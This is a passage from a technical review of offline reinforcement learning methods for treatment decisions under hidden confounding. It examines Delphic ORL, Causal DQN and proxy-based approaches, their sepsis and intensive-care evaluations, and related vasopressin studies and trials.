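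The effect of a given λ depends on the scale of the rewards, because the penalty is a variance. If a success counted as 100 instead of 1, the values would grow a hundredfold and the variance ten-thousandfold, so the threshold would fall from 17.8 to 0.178. Pace and colleagues tried λ values of 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1. In their sepsis plots, where the rewards are +1 and −1, the average delphic uncertainty never exceeds about 0.0011, so even a λ of 1 would lower the average target by only about 0.001. Penalties add up over a stay and some actions are more uncertain than average, but the effect still looks too small to change many decisions, unless the software rescales the penalty.

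They choose λ by off-policy evaluation, using held-out records to estimate how well each resulting policy would do. In a real hospital, those records would also lack *z*. Evaluation on the World 2 records would give A 0.6 and B 0.5, so it would select a λ too small to make the policy stop choosing A. Asking an expert to set λ instead would bring back some of the clinical judgement that the method was meant to reduce.

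### What the guarantees require

Pace and colleagues write that their approach "enjoys the performance guarantees established in prior offline RL work". In work such as Tianhe Yu and colleagues' MOPO, those guarantees require the penalty to be at least as large as the model's true error. If that holds everywhere, a policy's real value is at least as high as its penalised value, so a policy that scores well after the penalty will also perform well in practice.

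The paper does not show that delphic uncertainty meets this condition. If World 2 is real, A's recorded success rate is too high by 0.15, and the penalty covers that error only when λ is at least 26.7. A λ of 20 would still lead to the right choice, but without any guarantee. No λ is large enough to cover an error that all the trained worlds share. B's variance across Worlds 1 and 2 is 0, so its penalty is always 0, but in World 3 its success rate is only 0.35, compared with 0.5 in the records.

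### Other ways to be pessimistic

A penalty on the target is only one use for the uncertainty estimate, and Pace and colleagues describe several others.

An uncertainty threshold limits the maximum over next actions to those whose uncertainty is below the threshold, much as BCQ excludes actions that the clinicians rarely took. This avoids having to trade off value against uncertainty, but it discards an action just above the threshold, however good. In the sepsis simulation, this approach was too pessimistic.

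Sample weighting multiplies each record's contribution to the training loss by λ/*u*, so uncertain actions count for less. In behaviour cloning, this makes the learner copy low-uncertainty decisions more often. In Q-learning, the effect is less direct. All the records of A would get the same weight, so the weighted average of their outcomes would still be 0.6. Weighting can change the Q-value only through CQL's term or through the parameters the network shares between actions.

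The worst-world rule scores each action by its lowest Q-value in the ensemble, so it needs no λ. With Worlds 1 and 2, the scores are 0.45 for A and 0.5 for B, so the rule selects B. Adding World 3 lowers B's score to 0.35, and the rule selects A instead. A single low Q-value can therefore determine the choice, even if it comes from a world that fits the records poorly.

Pace and colleagues also tried subtracting the penalty from the reward in a model-based method, which learns to simulate patients and plans on the simulations. They left this version out of the comparison because it never did better than a random policy.

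### A proven lower limit instead of a penalty

Li and colleagues use neither the ensemble nor λ in Causal DQN, a version of the Deep Q-Network (Q-learning with a neural network). Causal DQN learns the lower limit they proved on an action's value. Each record updates the estimated value of every action. The recorded action gets the usual target, while every other action gets the lowest possible reward plus the discounted value of the worst next state, which the algorithm finds by sampling states and keeping the one with the lowest value.

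For A and B, the values settle at the lower limits given earlier, 0.30 and 0.25, so Causal DQN picks A. When the lowest reward is 0, this lower limit for a single decision is the share of all patients who received the treatment and did well. The rule therefore favours common treatments, because a treatment given to only 10% of patients would score 0.10 even if it cured all of them.

| Rule | A | B | Choice |
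|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 0.58 | 0.52 | A |
| Delphic target, λ = 20, Worlds 1 and 2 | 0.49 | 0.50 | B |
| Delphic target, λ = 20, Worlds 1 to 3 | 0.50 | 0.40 | A |
| Worst of Worlds 1 and 2 | 0.45 | 0.50 | B |
| Causal DQN | 0.30 | 0.25 | A |

Causal DQN guarantees that A will succeed in at least 30% of patients in any compatible world. The delphic penalty comes with no guarantee, but it leads to the better choice in World 2 with the right worlds and a large enough λ.

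The proof for Causal DQN assumes that a new hidden factor is drawn at every step. It therefore does not cover the main case that Delphic ORL addresses, in which a hidden factor, such as a patient's diabetes, lasts the whole hospital stay.

Li and colleagues tested the method on twelve Atari games in which the demonstrator saw the whole screen and the learner saw only part of it. In Pong, the demonstrator hits the ball to the centre only when the opponent is stuck in a corner, so shots to the centre look better than they are to a learner that can't see the opponent. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the demonstrator scores 1, Causal DQN averaged 1.04 after a million steps, and the three ordinary DQN learners averaged 0.09 to 0.13.

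These results are impressive, but the comparison did not include CQL or any other pessimistic offline method. The learner that practised directly in the masked games usually began to improve only after three million steps. Li and colleagues also chose to hide parts of the screen that a player can do without, whereas the severity of a patient's illness may be essential to choosing a treatment.

### Recovering the reward from proxies

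*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (Venkatesh and Malikopoulos, 2025) tries to remove the ambiguity by using the patient's previous and current recorded states as proxies for the hidden factor. If frail patients tend to deteriorate, two successive states carry some information about frailty. The method expresses the relation between recorded states as a product of matrices, some of which involve the hidden factor, and multiplies by inverse matrices until those cancel. This gives a formula for the expected reward that uses only recorded quantities.

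The formula requires invertible matrices and an extra observation to stand in for the patient's condition before the first record. The matrices are not invertible if the hidden factor changes independently at every step, because the past then carries no information about it. The method therefore needs a hidden factor that persists over time, unlike the proof for Causal DQN, which requires the factor to be drawn independently at each step.

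Even then, only the reward is identified. The model of how patients' states change still averages over the patients to whom clinicians chose to give each treatment. If clinicians gave treatment A mostly to mild cases, the model would predict a mild course for everyone on A.

In a simulated nine-hour treatment with four levels of severity, three treatments and a hidden risk profile, the resulting policy earned about 1.4% more than one that ignored confounding. It also predicted patients' states more accurately from the second hour on. But the example doesn't satisfy the theorem's conditions. Four levels of severity and two risk profiles make eight full states, and one of the matrices to be inverted has eight rows and four columns. A matrix must be square to have an inverse, and with the current definitions this one is square only if the hidden factor has a single value, which means there is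 no confounding. Proxies with more possible values, such as sequences of several past states, might fix this.

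## Tests on simulated sepsis, intensive-care records and clinicians

Pace and colleagues tested the method on a one-step problem, a sepsis simulator and records from an intensive-care unit in Bern, and collected opinions from a panel of six clinicians. They could measure each policy's actual performance in the one-step problem and the simulator, but had to estimate it for the hospital records.

### One decision, three actions

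The one-step test is the three-action example described earlier, in which a hidden factor makes two of the actions look better than they are.

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward in the records, true | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Average reward in the records, estimated | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| Average reward if everyone gets the action, true | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Average reward if everyone gets the action, world models' estimate | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
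| Delphic uncertainty | 0.29 | 0.02 | 0.28 |

Epistemic uncertainty was 0.02 for all three actions, so a penalty for limited data gave no reason to avoid any of them. Delphic uncertainty was high only for actions 1 and 3, so penalizing it led to the right choice, action 2, even though the world models still overestimated action 3's value by 0.18.

Values between 0 and 1 cannot have a variance above 0.25, so the reported 0.29 and 0.28 are probably standard deviations. In that case the variances are about 0.08, and λ would have to exceed about 1.5 to overturn the ranking in the records. Pace and colleagues describe searching values of λ up to 1.

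The test also suits the method, because the best action is the one without confounding. If the hidden factor had made actions 1 and 3 look worse than they are, the same penalty would have pushed the policy further from the best choice.

### Simulated sepsis

The simulator comes from Oberst and Sontag (2019). A patient's recorded state consists of heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen level and blood glucose. At each step the policy can give or withhold antibiotics, ventilation and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), so there are eight possible actions. The reward is +1 for recovery and −1 for death. An episode lasts at most 20 steps. One patient in five has diabetes, which changes the response to vasopressors.

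Pace and colleagues generated 10,000 steps of data with a near-optimal policy that had access to patients' diabetic status and took a random action 10% of the time. They then deleted diabetic status from the data, which gave a confounding strength Γ of 100. To weaken the confounding, they made the treatment of diabetic patients more like that of other patients.

The three kinds of uncertainty behaved roughly as the theory predicts. Epistemic uncertainty fell as the data grew from about 200 to 860 trajectories, aleatoric uncertainty rose with added noise in the reward, and delphic uncertainty rose with Γ. More data did not reduce delphic uncertainty, though a roughly fourfold increase is a modest test. Pace and colleagues describe each kind as responding most, but not exclusively, to its own cause.

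Delphic uncertainty was highest for vasopressors given alone, which fits the design of the simulator. It was lower when the patient received vasopressors with other treatments, which is harder to explain because diabetes should affect those combinations too.

With Γ = 46, the policies received these scores in the simulator, on a scale of 0 to 100. The margins are 95% confidence intervals over ten training runs.

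| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Online learning, by practising in the simulator | 67.8 ± 1.1 |
| Delphic ORL | 54.9 ± 4.6 |
| Q-learning with sample weighting | 44.7 ± 4.2 |
| BC with sample weighting | 39.6 ± 4.1 |
| BC | 38.5 ± 4.5 |
| Delphic ORL, only worlds within Γ = 46 | 32.7 ± 4.8 |
| CQL | 31.1 ± 3.5 |
| CQL with memory in the Q-value | 26.9 ± 3.1 |
| Uncertainty threshold | 24.6 ± 3.4 |
| CQL with memory in the Q-value and policy | 23.5 ± 2.0 |
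| BCQ | 18.5 ± 2.4 |
| Worst-world rule | 18.1 ± 2.0 |

Delphic ORL closed about 65% of the gap between CQL and online learning. This is the strongest result in the paper, because the simulator scores each policy directly and the margins are large. CQL and BCQ, which use the rewards, did worse than copying the recorded decisions. Giving CQL a memory made it worse still, which fits the argument that histories change once a new policy makes the decisions.

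The benefit depended heavily on how the algorithm used the uncertainty. The threshold and the worst-world rule both scored below plain CQL, and weighting the samples barely changed BC. A hospital that used the uncertainty estimate with another form of pessimism could therefore get a worse policy than if it had ignored confounding.

The results also depended on the strength of the penalty, λ, which Pace and colleagues varied from 0.001 to 10. A very low value gave ordinary offline learning, while a very high one made the penalty outweigh the rewards. It is still unclear how a penalty based on the tiny uncertainties in their sepsis plots could have this effect, and anyone trying to reproduce the score would need to find out.

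### What the discarded worlds contributed

With only the two worlds that satisfied the true limit of Γ = 46, the score dropped from 54.9 to 32.7, about the level of CQL. Part of the reason is that two worlds give an imprecise estimate of variance. If the worlds' values follow a normal distribution, the estimate's typical error is about 140% of the true variance, compared with 47% for ten worlds.

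A less favorable explanation is that the eight discarded worlds may have supplied most of the useful penalty. A world in which diabetes strongly determines treatment will tend to give vasopressors an unusual value. This raises the variance for the action that should be penalized, even though the world is wrong. The ensemble would then be flagging suspicious actions rather than sampling what might be true.

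The limit may also have been too strict. The hidden factor in the world models has no upper or lower bound, so one extreme, very improbable value could push Γ over the limit and disqualify an otherwise reasonable world.

Training more worlds would help separate these explanations. At the same pass rate, about 50 worlds would yield ten that satisfy the limit. If their score returned to around 55, the drop was caused by having too few worlds. If it stayed near 33, the method's success would depend on worlds that an informed expert would reject.

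### Intensive-care records from Bern

HiRID is a public database of more than 33,000 intensive-care admissions at Bern University Hospital. Pace and colleagues reduced each stay to at most 20 hours of hourly measurements, with just over 200 variables in the state. Every hour, the policy decides whether to give fluids and whether to give vasopressors. The reward is −1 for an hour of circulatory failure, +1 for an hour without it, and +2 for the hour just after recovery. Frequent rewards make a policy easier to evaluate than a single reward at the end, but these rewards omit survival and any drug harm that does not appear as circulatory failure.

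Nobody knows the true hidden confounders in these records, so Pace and colleagues created some by removing up to 14 recorded variables, including age, weight, sedation and various diagnoses. They trained the policies without these variables and restored them for the evaluation.

Pace and colleagues estimated Γ for each removed variable by comparing how often patients of similar severity received a treatment. Age had a Γ of 48.2, a neurological diagnosis 29.1 and an orthopaedic one 3.4, and all 14 variables together had about 200. Delphic uncertainty about vasopressors rose more when they removed age or the neurological diagnosis than when they removed the orthopaedic one. But they counted patients as similar in severity if they fell in the same fifth on one organ-failure score, while the learner is given about 200 variables. Some of the difference in treatment between old and young patients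 may therefore come from variables still in the records, in which case the true Γ would be lower.

The evaluation is doubly robust, meaning that it combines two estimates and needs only one of them to be right:

$$V(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\hat{\pi}_b(a|s,z)}\big(r-Q(s,a,z)\big)+Q(s,\pi(s),z)\right]$$

The last term is a neural network's estimate of how well the new policy would do for a patient with hidden factor *z*. The first term corrects this estimate with the recorded outcomes, giving more weight to decisions that the clinicians seldom made for such patients. The earlier example of treatments A and B shows why restoring *z* removes the bias. Suppose the network's estimate is 0 everywhere, and the policy gives A to everyone. Among 1,000 patients, the 280 successes in mild cases count 1/0.8 = 1.25 times each, and the 20 in severe cases count 1/0.2 = 5 times each. The total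 is 450, which gives the correct success rate of 0.45.

As printed, the formula compares one hour's reward with a value for the whole remaining stay, which is correct only if the stay involves a single decision. For a longer stay, the formula should add the discounted value of the next state to *r*. The paper's formula for training *Q* includes that term, so its omission here may be a misprint.

These are some of the scores, again on a scale of 0 to 100:

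| Removed variables | Γ | BCQ | BC | CQL | Delphic ORL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 14 | about 200 | 54.6 | 59.6 | 59.3 | 62.2 |
| Age | 48.2 | 58.8 | 64.7 | 64.4 | 66.5 |
| Neurological diagnosis | 29.1 | 55.0 | 61.8 | 59.6 | 65.7 |
| Weight | 8.3 | 60.1 | 64.2 | 65.4 | 66.3 |
| Surgical status | 3.2 | 62.2 | 64.3 | 67.4 | 66.8 |
| None | 1 | 62.6 | 65.4 | 68.2 | 67.6 |

In all seven settings with Γ above 11, Delphic ORL's confidence interval lies entirely above those of the other methods. In the nine settings with Γ below 9, its interval overlaps with CQL's. This is the desired pattern, with a gain where confounding is strong and little loss where it is weak. But the gains are much smaller than in the simulator, at 2.6 points over BC with all 14 variables removed. The intervals also cover only the variation between ten training runs, not the chance that another group of patients or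 another evaluation model would give a different ranking.

The evaluation can't correct for factors that the hospital never recorded, such as a patient's appearance. The Γ of 1 in the last row therefore means only that Pace and colleagues added no confounding of their own. They acknowledge that unrecorded factors motivate the method and that they had to ignore them.

Pace and colleagues also compared the policies' choices with the clinicians'. In the main text they write that Delphic ORL stayed closer to the recorded actions than the offline baselines did, but the detailed figures are mixed. Delphic ORL differed from the records less than both CQL and BCQ in 11 of 16 settings. With all 14 variables removed, it differed most, in 35.2% of decisions, compared with 33.4% for CQL, 32.2% for BCQ and 19.7% for BC. It also differed most with only age removed. So in the two settings with the strongest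 confounding, the penalty was not simply pulling the policy towards common practice.

Such departures also make the evaluation less reliable. If a policy always takes its preferred action, the ratio in the formula is 0 wherever the clinician chose a different one. For those decisions, about a third of the total, no recorded outcome corrects the network's estimate.

Delphic ORL differed most from the clinicians when patients were severely ill, prescribing less fluid and fewer vasopressors. One clinician said that missing information would make them more conservative too. But withholding a drug from a patient in shock has its own risks, and the clinicians who gave it may have had good reasons that aren't in the records.

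### Six clinicians

Pace and colleagues also asked six clinicians from Switzerland and the United Kingdom, ranging from junior doctors to heads of department, to judge 45 synthetic patient trajectories. They built the trajectories by sampling each variable from the hospital data and kept those on which the policies disagreed. For each trajectory, the clinicians saw 12 variables and two treatment options in random order, one from BC and the other from either Delphic ORL or CQL.

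With all 14 variables removed, the clinicians preferred Delphic ORL to BC about 58% of the time, and CQL to BC about 41% of the time. With nothing removed, they preferred BC to both.

This is weak support. The clinicians agreed with one another only 66% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. If the 45 trajectories were spread evenly over the five levels of missing information, each level had at most 54 answers, and a figure of 58% would have a margin of error of about 13 points. Choosing cases of disagreement makes differences easier to find, but the percentages then do not describe ordinary patients.

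The clinicians also could not see the variables hidden from the policies. A doctor who does not know a patient's age cannot tell whether a policy has misjudged its effect. The test therefore measured whether a recommendation looked sensible to someone with the same incomplete information, and there were no patient outcomes to compare it with.

### Retrospective scores and a randomised trial

As of December 2026, there seems to be no independent replication of these results or direct comparison with another method for hidden confounding. A 2026 thesis, *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, discusses the algorithm as related work and accepts that the original experiments show it accounts for uncertainty from hidden confounding. Evidence on how reliable scores from hospital records are has to come from studies of other learned treatment rules.

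The most prominent study is *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025). It used reinforcement learning on the records of 3,608 patients to decide when to start vasopressin, which doctors often add when the standard vasopressor, norepinephrine, is not enough. In three external datasets with 10,217 patients, the learned rule would have given vasopressin to 87% of patients, while only 31% received it. The rule would also have started it at a lower median norepinephrine dose, 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute instead of 0.37. Treatment that matched the rule was associated with lower odds of death in hospital, with an odds ratio of 0.81 after adjustment for recorded differences between patients.

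The result lost statistical significance when the researchers used two-hour steps instead of one-hour steps, or weighted the parts of the reward equally. They also calculated an E-value of 1.46, meaning that a hidden confounder linked to both matching treatment and mortality by a risk ratio of 1.46 each could explain the whole association. The records lacked the source of the infection and the time doctors brought it under control, either of which might plausibly be such a confounder. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians interpreting such studies, describes the benefit as larger than expected and advises caution. In pooled trials of vasopressin and similar drugs, the relative risk of death was 0.95 (confidence interval 0.87 to 1.04).

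Quite different rules can also look good when patients whose care matched a rule are compared with those whose care did not. de Nadal (2026), in *Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock*, studied 155 patients at a hospital whose protocol was to withhold vasopressin until norepinephrine reached 0.25. Mortality was 30.6% when doctors followed the protocol and 52.6% when they did not. The learned rule would often start vasopressin below that dose. These findings conflict only partly, because most departures from the protocol involved giving vasopressin too late or not at all. The difference in mortality may also arise simply because patients who are easy to treat by any rule do better.

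The same kind of evidence still supports new systems. Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026) examines VentPilot, which uses offline reinforcement learning to recommend ventilator settings. Patients whose care resembled its recommendations had 5.0 more days off the ventilator in one hospital's records and 3.1 more in another's. VentPilot also scored higher than the clinicians in an evaluation with fitted Q-values, the technique Pace and colleagues used to train their evaluation network. Doctors at both hospitals treated patients without using its advice.

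A randomised trial has now compared earlier and later treatment with vasopressin. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock* describes the trial, VASSPR, in which 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho alternated between telling doctors to start vasopressin when other vasopressors reached the equivalent of 0.1 micrograms of norepinephrine per kilogram per minute and telling them to wait until 0.4. In October 2026, Quotidiano Sanità's *Shock settico. Anticipare la vasopressina non migliora sopravvivenza e recupero* reported that starting earlier brought no benefit among 3,959 patients, evidently those in VASSPR. Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Septischer Schock* (2026) likewise reported that earlier use does not lower mortality.

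The trial makes the retrospective result harder to believe, though it does not refute a rule that picks the moment for each patient, because it tested two fixed thresholds. A rule that gives vasopressin to 87% of patients, usually starting it at a lower dose of norepinephrine than doctors do now, is much like starting early for everyone. Any real advantage would have to come from which patients it treats and when. Kalimouttou and colleagues call for randomised trials before anyone uses the rule at the bedside.

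The HiRID evaluation has an advantage over these studies because Pace and colleagues knew which variables they had removed and could put them back. The scores are reasonable evidence that Delphic ORL handles the loss of those variables better than CQL does. They are much weaker evidence that patients would do better under its policy than under their doctors' care, because the doctors' unrecorded reasons for their treatment decisions are missing from both the training data and the evaluation.
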